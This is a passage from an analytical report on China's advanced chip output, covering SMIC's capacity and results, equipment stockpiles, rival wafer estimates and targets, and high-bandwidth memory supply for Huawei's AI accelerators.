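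SMIC has described this problem in its own plants. On the February call, Zhao said the company had bought key equipment early but might not yet have bought the supporting equipment, so its machines "might not form complete production lines this year". He said this was why SMIC would add only about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026, a fifth less than it added in 2025 for about the same spending.

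Export restrictions explain only part of the mismatch. Zhao said that approvals outside SMIC's control had slowed some deliveries. He also said that SMIC had ordered early because queues were growing and it wanted spare capacity for customers who suddenly needed it. Some suppliers had then finished ahead of schedule and asked SMIC to take the machines.

Zhao also did not say which machines were idle or what chips they were for. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* assumes they were advanced tools, and that SMIC would mainly expand its older lines in the meantime. That is plausible, because the restrictions are tightest on advanced production. But when Zhao explained how to convert spending into capacity, he used 28, 40 and 55 nm as examples. His statement is good evidence that SMIC has trouble assembling complete lines, but weaker evidence of how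 much 7 nm-class capacity it has lost.

A similar delay had happened before. In early 2023, Zhao said late deliveries of "bottleneck equipment" would probably set the Jingcheng factory back by one or two quarters, and SMIC then confirmed that it had postponed mass production there. He had already warned of "uncontrollable factors" in the supply of tools while the Beijing and Shenzhen plants were under construction, according to Pan of the South China Morning Post.

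A line with idle machines can also go from almost nothing to full capacity within months once the missing tools arrive, whether from abroad or from a Chinese supplier. Estimating China's output from its scanner imports will therefore probably give too high a figure for today, but an estimate based on current output could miss how suddenly production might rise.

### Stockpiles, foreign parts and Chinese tools

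Chinese chipmakers have bought foreign machines in bulk whenever they expected new restrictions. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) describes how the timing of controls allows this. The United States usually signals its controls in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands adopt matching ones about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies place rush orders for years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery. Many key suppliers were earning well over 40% of their revenue in China. As of September 2025, ASML's older 1980-series immersion scanners, which can make 7 nm-class chips, could still be shipped to China, even to certain SMIC sites.

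Stockpiling works less well for maintaining chipmaking machines. Each machine needs replacement pumps, valves and seals for as long as it runs, as well as engineers who know how to restore its accuracy after a repair. SMIC's maintenance mishap in 2025 illustrates how sensitive the process is. If a machine stops for lack of a part, the line loses that machine's share of capacity, and the owner may have to take parts from another machine to repair it.

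Chinese-made tools may still depend on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues point out that companies such as VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of vacuum components, can sell to China because Switzerland has no matching export controls. Factories also need foreign materials. According to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography. A factory with Chinese scanners would still have to import almost all of this coating.

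China's toolmakers are strongest outside lithography. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that the domestic equipment industry has made "meaningful progress, except in lithography", though the article adds that foreign machines still far outperform local ones. The main companies cover different parts of the line:

- Naura has the broadest range, including machines for etching, deposition, heat treatment and cleaning.
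- AMEC specialises in etching with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly evaluating its tools for their factories in China in August 2026, according to TechNode.
- SiCarrier copies many kinds of foreign tool. It had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025.
- SMEE and Aishengna make scanners, SMEE mostly dry ones and Aishengna immersion ones.

Samsung and SK Hynix's interest in AMEC is a good sign for China, because both companies have long experience with the best foreign machines. Their interest may also partly reflect a wish to hedge against US restrictions on their Chinese plants. Multipatterning uses etching and deposition more than any other steps, so Chinese strength there helps SMIC where its need is growing fastest. China is more likely to be weak in inspection and measurement, where the American company KLA dominates, and a factory that can't find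 its defects quickly will be slow to improve its yield.

SMEE said in November 2026 that several of its dry scanners had processed a total of over ten million wafers on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers. At 165 exposures an hour and 92% uptime, one machine could process ten million wafers in less than eight years. A handful of scanners could therefore have done all the work, so SMEE may have sold very few.

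Every new toolmaker also has trouble getting a first trial, because chipmakers running near capacity don't want to risk wafers on an unproven machine. JHICC, a former memory maker on a US blacklist, offers one solution. Nikkei Asia reports that it has become a key site where Chinese companies test equipment and materials on a working production line.

### Who is expanding

SMIC has factories in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen. It developed its 7 nm-class production in Shanghai, and Liang Mong Song, the other co-CEO, has led the effort to repeat it in Beijing, three people told Nikkei Asia. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that SMIC is also expanding advanced capacity in Shenzhen. Repeating a known process should be quicker than developing one, as long as the second site can get the same machines. With different machines, engineers must adjust and qualify many steps again.

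Hua Hong is behind SMIC. It has joined SMIC's effort with technical support from Huawei, but Tom's Hardware says it is still expanding production at 28 and 22 nm. A licence for SMIC's processes would spare it much of the development work, but it would still need the tools and the experience to get good yields.

Hua Hong's announced projects will not add to China's 7 nm capacity. ChinaTechNews describes the Wuxi plant as an expansion of "advanced" operations, but it will make specialty chips, on 55,000 wafers a month. ChinaTechNews gives a completion date of December 2027, while TrendForce gives January 2027 for what appears to be the same project. Hua Hong is also acquiring an existing factory, Fab 5, from the Shanghai chipmaker HLMC, which will increase Hua Hong's capacity but not China's total.

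The third group is companies linked to Huawei in southern China. Nikkei Asia describes PengXinWei as a base for Huawei's chip research and pilot lines. Huawei and the Dongguan city government also support Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, which was set up only in late 2023 and aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

Accounts of how far these companies have come differ sharply. Patel and colleagues, citing other reporting, wrote in September 2025 that Huawei's own factories might together outproduce SMIC by 2026. They estimate that Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, which equals SMIC's entire capital spending that year. Five months later, Nikkei Asia described pilot lines and companies "gearing up", which suggests much less progress. Both accounts could be right if Huawei has bought the machines but is still installing and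 qualifying them. Huawei also bought some equipment to take apart and copy.

Spreading the work across more companies gives China more chances to succeed, but it may worsen the shortage of matched tools, because three half-equipped factories produce less than one fully equipped factory. The authorities already decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets, and they may have to ration tools among factories too.

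### SMIC's results for 2026

SMIC's quarterly results are the best regular data on Chinese chip production. The table combines the second-quarter filing from SMIC (2026) with the third-quarter figures in 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Added capacity is the change in SMIC's total, converted to 300 mm wafers.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.51 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
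| Gross margin | 20.1% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Utilisation | 93.1% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Capital spending | $1.56 billion | $1.84 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Monthly capacity added (300 mm wafers) | 8,600 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

SMIC added about 25,700 wafers of monthly capacity in nine months, so it needed another 14,300 in the last quarter to reach its plan. It had added 16,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so this was achievable. Spending was further behind, at $4.5 billion of the roughly $8 billion planned. In November, Zhao said slow deliveries would not prevent the year's expansion but might disrupt the spending plan, according to IT之家.

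SMIC's existing lines had little spare capacity. The company aims for a utilisation rate of about 95% and keeps the rest for research and development, according to TrendForce. Utilisation exceeded that target in the third quarter, and SMIC forecast a slight fall in the fourth, partly because it planned to run more engineering and research wafers. Some of those wafers may be for new advanced processes, but Zhao did not say.

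Prices rose as well. 凤凰网财经 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent wafer in the third quarter, 11% more than a year earlier, but warns that the change partly reflects a different mix of products. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) reports that the agreed increases were taking effect in batches. SMIC's management expected about half of fourth-quarter growth to come from higher volumes and the rest from better prices and products.

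These figures don't measure 7 nm production, because SMIC does not break down its capacity, utilisation or prices by node. Much of the growth came from chips that support AI servers without doing the computing, such as controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, which manage power. These chips use older processes, and customers have booked SMIC's BCD capacity through the end of 2027. Smartphones' share of wafer revenue fell from 21.5% to 14.3% in a year. SMIC reports sales by product type but has no category for AI accelerators. Even 20,000 advanced wafers a month would be about 4% of its total capacity.

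SMIC's results imply that it added at most about 25,700 wafers of advanced capacity in the first nine months of 2026, unless it converted older lines or has advanced lines that it leaves out of its totals. Most of the capacity it added was probably for older chips. SMIC's capital spending may also not reflect all of its effort to expand, since it put another $2.3 billion into associated companies in the second and third quarters. At least some of these are investment funds, and SMIC did not name the companies that received the money in the third quarter.

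### TSMC's expansion

TSMC shows how fast a foundry can grow when it can buy any tool on the market. It expected its 2 nm process, introduced in late 2025, to reach nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to TechNode. It was also on course for 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm. In one year, the 2 nm process alone was due to gain more than twice the capacity that SMIC planned to add across all its nodes.

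Money explains part of the difference, since TSMC's budget for 2026 is about eight times SMIC's. TSMC is adding three 3 nm plants, in Taiwan, Arizona and Kumamoto, Japan. It is also converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which avoids the wait for a new building and lets it keep many of the machines. SMIC can convert older lines too, but may struggle to get the extra tools that a denser process needs.

TSMC's budget includes $12 billion to $19 billion for everything other than advanced processes, including advanced packaging. Even the lower figure exceeds SMIC's total capital spending. Zhao said on the February call that competitors were giving up older production and using the space for advanced packaging, which left more orders for SMIC's mature lines.

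TSMC also has to wait for machines, but it can order a complete set for each line and coordinate the deliveries. SMIC buys some machines when it can and waits for permission or a domestic substitute for others. To meet China's nearer-term target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, the country's capacity would have to grow almost as fast as TSMC's at 2 nm, without the same freedom to buy machines.

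## China's reported production targets and the estimates of present output

Both of China's reported targets come from unnamed people who spoke to Nikkei Asia in February 2026. Two people said that China aims to raise its output of "relatively advanced chips" from less than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. One of the two added that the country wants an additional 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

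The 2030 figure is less well sourced and harder to interpret. The total would be 600,000 wafers if the 500,000 are added to the first 100,000, or about 520,000 if they are added to present output. Some of the 500,000 may not be 7 nm wafers, because Nikkei Asia counts 10 nm as advanced and gives no node for the 2030 target. The figures are almost certainly monthly, although no time unit is given, because a present output of 20,000 wafers a year would be under 1,700 a month, far below any other recent estimate.

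Nikkei Asia's sources had doubts about the plan. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC said it was "hard to reach the sky in one step". Others thought even a drastic increase would not meet all of China's demand for advanced chips. The newspaper gave no breakdown by company or factory, so outsiders can't check the plan against building sites or tool orders.

### How the figures changed in retelling

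Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) kept the word "additional" but left out how many people supplied each figure. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) replaced the single person with "some sources" and attributed the 2030 target to Beijing. All About Industries changed the 100,000 wafers to a monthly figure. Tom's Hardware kept "additional" in its text, but the phrase "targeting half a million monthly by 2030" in its headline reads as a total. Someone who saw only the later versions could easily conclude that the Chinese government had announced a plan for 500,000 wafers a month.

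Wafers also get confused with chips. In June 2025 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that SMIC would have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that year. The National (2025) presented this as contradicting Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. But Jefferies was counting wafers per month, while Kessler was counting accelerators per year. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* uses a ratio of about eight Ascend 910Cs per wafer, assuming a 20% yield. At that rate, 200,000 accelerators need 25,000 wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month. Both figures could therefore be right if most of SMIC's advanced wafers went to phone chips and other products, or if something other than wafer supply limited Huawei's output.

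A third kind of "wafer" target concerns the blank silicon discs that chipmakers buy and print circuits on. KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* covers the share of these discs that Chinese suppliers provide. Reaching 70% would make China's factories less dependent on imported material, but it would not add chipmaking capacity.

### What Beijing and the companies have published

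Beijing's published plans are much vaguer. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, released in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other technologies, but they do not set a wafer production target for any node.

State funding is easier to measure. The third phase of the national chip investment fund, Big Fund III, dates from May 2024 and has $47.5 billion, according to Enki AI's *SMIC’s AI Chip Strategy 2026*. SMIC is a main beneficiary, but the fund has to support the whole industry. Patel and colleagues report that the fund has put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT. Local governments and state-backed investors also pay for individual factories, so the fund is only part of total state funding.

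The most specific public goal comes from the executives of 13 leading companies, who want China to meet 80% of its own chip needs by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). The share was around 33% in 2024, according to All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*. The target covers all chips, most of which are made on older processes, so China could reach it and still be short of AI accelerators.

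The same plan's technical milestones are stable 14 nm production and a 7 nm line built and tested entirely with Chinese equipment. A single all-Chinese line is modest compared with 500,000 extra wafers a month. The two goals are compatible only if the larger expansion relies mostly on foreign machines, or if Chinese toolmakers advance much faster than these executives expect.

The chipmakers have said even less. SMIC doesn't describe any of its plants as advanced. It probably has good reason not to, since it is on the US Entity List and naming a 7 nm plant would show US officials which plant to restrict next. Hua Hong's announced expansion is for specialty chips. In August 2026, six months after the Nikkei Asia story, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

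### The rival estimates

Outsiders have produced at least six other sets of figures. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below in SemiAnalysis in September 2025, and called their numbers conservative. The Swiss bank UBS based its figures, which Tom's Hardware quoted in February 2026, on conversations with people in the industry. Morgan Stanley's forecast, as reported by Index.vn, includes everything at 12 nm and below.

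In the newest forecast, Goldman Sachs expects China's shortfall in wafers of 7 nm and below to shrink from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). The "66% self-sufficiency" in the headline of Li's *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (2026) evidently comes from this forecast, since a 34% shortfall leaves 66% of demand met.

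| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | Output of "relatively advanced" chips, all of China | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | Two unnamed people |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Analysts' estimate |
| Jefferies, June 2025 | SMIC's "advanced node" capacity | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | Bank's forecast |
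| UBS, early 2026 | Several companies' "advanced" factories | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; reported target of 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 | Industry conversations |
| Morgan Stanley, undated | China's production, 12 nm and below | 8,000 in 2023; 20,000 by 2027; 42,000 by 2028; 50,000 by 2030 | Bank's forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | China's supply, 7 nm and below | About 10,000 in 2025 (implied); 410,000 in 2035 | Model of capacity and yield |
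| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Huawei's Ascend chips | None given; at most 200,000 chips in 2025 | Official assessment |

Goldman's figure for 2025 can be calculated from its other numbers. Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026) gives forecast demand of 619,000 wafers a month in 2035 after growth of 17% a year, which implies demand of about 129,000 a month in 2025. Domestic supply met 8% of that, or roughly 10,000 wafers a month. Working back from the forecast domestic supply of 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, at 46% growth a year, gives nearly the same result.

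UBS's figures can be read in two ways. The bank wrote that "capacity expansion" at advanced factories could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware treats these figures as total capacity, but read literally, they are the amounts added each year. The literal reading fits the reported target for 2027 better. Adding both years gives 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and another year at the 2026 pace gives 130,000 to 170,000, a range that includes the target. If the figures are totals, capacity would have to almost triple in 2027 alone to reach the target.

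### Why the estimates differ

Analysts define "advanced" chips differently. Patel and colleagues and Goldman Sachs include chips at 7 nm and below, while Morgan Stanley includes those at 12 nm and below. UBS appears to include 22 and 28 nm as well, according to Tom's Hardware. The definition can greatly change the estimate of China's share. The Federal Reserve (2025) calculated that in late 2023 China had 17.6% of world capacity for "advanced" chips, which it defined as 6 to 27 nm, but none at 5 nm and below.

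Different definitions can't explain every gap, though. Morgan Stanley uses the broader definition, so its figure should be higher, but its 20,000 wafers for 2027 is a quarter of what Patel and colleagues expect from SMIC alone. Either one of them is badly wrong about how many working machines SMIC has, or Morgan Stanley is counting something narrower than installed capacity.

That second possibility might reconcile several of the estimates. Suppose SMIC had installed capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, as Patel and colleagues estimated. Nikkei Asia's sources could be right that output was under 20,000 if many of the machines were waiting for matching tools or going through qualification. Goldman's figure of about 10,000 would also fit if the bank counts only working chips. Kim (2026) reports in *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* that Goldman puts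 SMIC's advanced yield at 23% in 2026, and 23% of 45,000 is about 10,400.

But Goldman's forecast for 2035 complicates this explanation. Kim reports that the bank expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year from 2026 to 2031, and then 20,000 a year until 2035. Starting from 45,000, SMIC would reach 305,000 to 425,000 wafers a month by 2035. At the 75% yield Goldman assumes for that year, this equals 229,000 to 319,000 fully working wafers, well short of 410,000. Either other Chinese companies make up the difference, or the 410,000 are ordinary wafers and Goldman thinks China made very few of them in 2025.

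SMIC's utilisation rate offers a partial check on how much capacity was idle. In the first quarter of 2026, SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.078 million 8-inch equivalents, according to AnySilicon, or about 479,000 wafers of 300 mm. It used 93.1% of that, leaving capacity for about 33,000 wafers idle. This is consistent with an advanced line that had capacity for 45,000 wafers and produced 20,000, since only 25,000 of its capacity would be idle. By the third quarter, SMIC's idle share had fallen to 2.7%, or about 13,400 wafers. If SMIC had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month and included all of it in its totals, it must have been processing at least 31,600 of them a month by then. However, SMIC may leave unfinished lines out of its reported capacity, which would make this check invalid.

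The estimates also cover different companies. Patel and colleagues count only SMIC and say that Huawei's own factories would add to their figure. UBS refers to several companies' factories. The target reported by Nikkei Asia is for the whole country, so China could reach it even if SMIC fell well short of 100,000 wafers.

Three of the higher estimates for 2025 may not be independent. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* was published early that year, and Wccftech's article based on it quotes its sources as saying that SMIC was "targeting" 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. In June, Jefferies forecast nearly 50,000, and in September, Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000. Analysts can repeat a company's target until it looks like a measurement, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

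### What each source stands to gain

US officials who administer export controls have a reason to give low figures for Chinese output, because low output suggests that the controls work, but they also have a reason to emphasise the threat when they ask for money. In June 2025, Kessler said that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He also warned Congress against "a false sense of security". In July 2026, he asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and gave no newer estimate of Chinese production (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

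People who want tighter controls disagree about how many chips China can make. The House Select Committee on China (2025) doubted that China could make chips like the Ascend 910C at scale "or even at all", and credited restrictions on equipment and memory. Patel and colleagues also want stricter controls, but considered the 200,000 figure far too low and argued that SMIC was expanding because the existing rules were "flimsy". Supporters of controls can use a low estimate to argue that the controls are worth keeping or a high one to argue that the controls have gaps, so knowing that a source favours controls doesn't tell a reader which way to adjust its estimate.

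Investment banks sell research to people who trade chip shares. Forecasts of rapid growth attract clients, but banks lose credibility if they are often wrong. Their forecasts have also changed quickly. Goldman now expects Chinese chip companies to invest $82 billion in 2030, up 79% from the roughly $46 billion it expected a year earlier, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). The industry is hard to predict a decade ahead when expected spending can rise that much in a year.

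Nikkei Asia's sources may have had motives too, since people inside Chinese companies might exaggerate a target to impress investors or to discourage Washington from further restrictions. But the same sources put present output below most outside estimates, which would be surprising if they were trying to make China look strong.

### The growth each target requires

The table presents UBS's figures as totals, as Tom's Hardware does. For comparison, it includes a global forecast from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, as reported in SMM's *SEMI*.

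| Target or forecast | From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia's nearer target, in one year | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 in early 2027 | Over 400% |
| The same target, in two years | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 in early 2028 | Over 124% |
| Nikkei Asia's 2030 target | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 520,000–600,000 at end of 2030 | About 100% |
| Target reported by UBS | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | 150,000–160,000 at end of 2027 | 73–131% |
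| Goldman Sachs | About 10,000 in 2025 | 410,000 in 2035 | 46% |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at end of 2025 | 80,000 in 2027 | 33% |
| Morgan Stanley | 8,000 in 2023 | 50,000 in 2030 | 30% |
| World capacity, 7 nm and below | 850,000 in 2024 | 1.4 million in 2028 | About 14% |

China's small base makes high growth rates easier to reach, but the difficulty of the nearer target, 100,000 wafers, depends on how much capacity China already has. If it has capacity for 20,000, it must add 80,000 in two years at most. At the $2 billion to $4 billion per 10,000 wafers estimated earlier, that would cost $16 billion to $32 billion, while SMIC spends about $8 billion a year on all its factories. If China already has capacity for 45,000, it needs 55,000 more and only has to grow by about 49% a year. On Patel and colleagues' path, SMIC reaches 80,000 in 2027, so Huawei's factories would have to contribute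 the other 20,000.

Under Goldman's assumptions, installed capacity could also reach 100,000 wafers by the end of 2027. SMIC's expansion plans give some reason for caution, because adding even 30,000 advanced wafers of capacity a year, the bottom of Goldman's range, would take three-quarters of the 40,000 that SMIC planned to add across all its processes in 2026.

China could plausibly have about 100,000 wafers a month of installed 7 nm-class capacity in 2028, but its output will probably take longer to reach that level. The one-year version of the target is not credible, because tools take too long to arrive and pass qualification.

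The 2030 target is much less plausible. SEMI expects the world to add 550,000 wafers of monthly capacity at 7 nm and below between 2024 and 2028. China alone would have to add almost as much in just under five years, without EUV machines. By the earlier rough estimates, it would need about 280 immersion scanners and $100 billion to $200 billion. The money might be available over five years, but the scanners would be far harder to get, since Aishengna plans to make only about 25 by the end of 2027. Goldman, whose forecast is among the most optimistic, expects SMIC to add 150,000 to 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2030, at most half of the reported figure.

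The target still makes some sense as an aspiration. Goldman's demand figures imply that China will need about 280,000 advanced wafers a month in 2030. If only half the dies on SMIC's wafers work by then, as the bank assumes, 600,000 wafers would provide about as many good chips as 300,000 wafers on which every die worked. A planner who wanted full self-sufficiency and expected poor yields could set a target of around 500,000 without considering whether the factories could be built in time.

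Demand will not limit the expansion. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Goldman expects Chinese demand from AI servers to grow by 42% a year to 2035. Its figures imply demand for roughly 176,000 wafers a month in 2027, before allowing for yield, so even an output of 100,000 a month that year would fall well short.

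### How earlier targets fared

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. Commentators usually treat this as the target for chips. In 2024, domestic suppliers provided around 33% of chips.

China came close when self-sufficiency is measured by volume. Kim reports Goldman's estimate that this measure rose from 38% in 2010 to about 70% in June 2026. It gives a cheap power-management chip the same weight as an AI accelerator, so it favours a country that makes mostly simple chips. Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*, reports that Chinese companies made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, which is growth of about 16% a year. Wang attributes this growth to mature chips, memory, packaging and equipment. China has expanded production quickly once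 its companies could buy or make all the tools, but much more slowly where they couldn't.

The closest precedent for the 100,000-wafer target is the goal that CSIS reported for SMIC, 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues' estimate suggests that SMIC may have come within 10% of that goal if it referred to installed capacity, but Nikkei Asia's sources imply that SMIC missed it by at least 60% if it referred to output. Officials might declare the 100,000-wafer target met when the machines are installed, long before the factories produce that many wafers.

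Sceptics have a poor record as well. In early 2024 Alan Estevez, then the head of US export controls, called SMIC's 7 nm process "low-yield", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. Other Commerce Department officials had questioned whether China could make advanced chips at scale. Estevez may well have been right about yield, and Goldman's 23% suggests that the problem persists. But SMIC kept expanding and moved on to N+3, because Chinese customers had no other supplier. Morgan Stanley expects domestic production to meet China's "core sovereignty needs" around 2028 with only 42,000 wafers a month, according to GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*. China may therefore be able to supply its most important users long before it nears either target in the Nikkei Asia story.

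## Memory and packaging as limits on finished accelerators

An AI company can't use a logic die from SMIC until another factory has packaged it with memory. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both consider high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic wafers, the main current limit on Huawei's accelerator output. If they are right, more 7 nm capacity will add few accelerators until China's memory makers can supply enough HBM.

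### Why language models need fast memory

A language model answers a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it must read the model's parameters again, along with the intermediate results stored for that conversation.

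Memory bandwidth caps the speed of decoding because the chip must read the model's parameters to generate each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 GB in total. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which moves 4 TB a second, can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The 950PR, at 1.6 TB a second, can generate at most about 23. Operators can generate more tokens from each reading of the parameters by serving many users at once, but the chip must still read each user's stored results separately.

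HBM is fast because it connects to the logic die through many data pins, and its bandwidth is the number of pins multiplied by the speed of each. A stack built to the newest standard, HBM4, has 2,048 data pins. In February 2027, Samsung will present an enhanced version that runs at 17 gigabits per second per pin, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). With 2,048 pins, one such stack would carry about 4.4 TB a second, more than the 950DT gets from its four stacks.

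### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in an unusual shape. The main steps are:

1. A memory factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer and leaves room in each for vertical connections.
2. Etching machines cut deep, narrow holes in the silicon, and deposition machines line them and fill them with copper. Engineers call these connections through-silicon vias (TSVs).
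3. The factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs.
4. It cuts the wafer into dies and discards those that fail electrical tests.
5. Bonding machines stack eight or 12 good dies on a base die, usually joining each to the next with tiny balls of solder called microbumps.
6. The factory tests the finished stack, which a packaging company later mounts beside the logic die.

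The dies have to be thinned because a stack can't be taller than about 775 micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Sixteen dies of 50 micrometres each would come to 800 micrometres, before counting the solder between them.

One bad layer can ruin a memory stack, so if each layer succeeds with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*ⁿ. At 97% per layer, 78% of eight-layer stacks and 69% of 12-layer stacks work. At 90%, the figures fall to 43% and 28%. Testing the dies before stacking removes many faulty ones, but the thin silicon can still crack or warp during bonding, and each failure wastes the good dies in the same stack.

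This arithmetic helps explain the gap between China and the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, is only 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% for SK Hynix, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If those figures refer to eight-layer stacks, CXMT adds 82% to 86% of layers successfully and SK Hynix about 96%. CXMT could therefore more than double its output by making each step moderately more reliable.

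### The foreign stockpile

Huawei's accelerators have relied heavily on South Korean memory. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, and the press had discussed the coming controls for months, so both Samsung and its Chinese customers had reason to hurry. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

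Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile was left by 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one finished package in five fails. Including those lost in failed packages, each working 910C uses ten stacks and each older 910B uses five. Huawei's production of about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025 would therefore have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million could supply 280,000 more 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2025 would raise that to 430,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected a shortage by the end of 2025, so the stockpile seems to have lasted somewhat longer.

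Smugglers still bring some HBM into China. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays The Information's account of how they do it. US rules ban the export of HBM on its own, but the restrictions on a package depend on its processor, so packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for data centre use. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops heat them until the solder softens and lift off the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. A broker in Shenzhen said an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

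Nobody knows how much memory arrives this way. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, criticized the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes or seizures. Epoch AI estimates that there is enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, but calls the estimate speculative. Epoch took unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and converted them into memory at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, a 24 GB stack costs about $167 per gigabyte. Middlemen may take most of the difference, but if the distributors have raised their own prices sharply, the same revenue represents much less memory.

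### CXMT and XMC

CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron shared nearly all of the HBM market, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to move a growing share of its wafers to HBM, and Epoch AI uses these forecasts in its model. The last column below shows CXMT's total wafers, calculated by dividing its HBM wafers by their share of the total.

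| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Implied total DRAM wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given | not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | about 350,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | about 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

Epoch AI assumes XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all its output to Huawei. It expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

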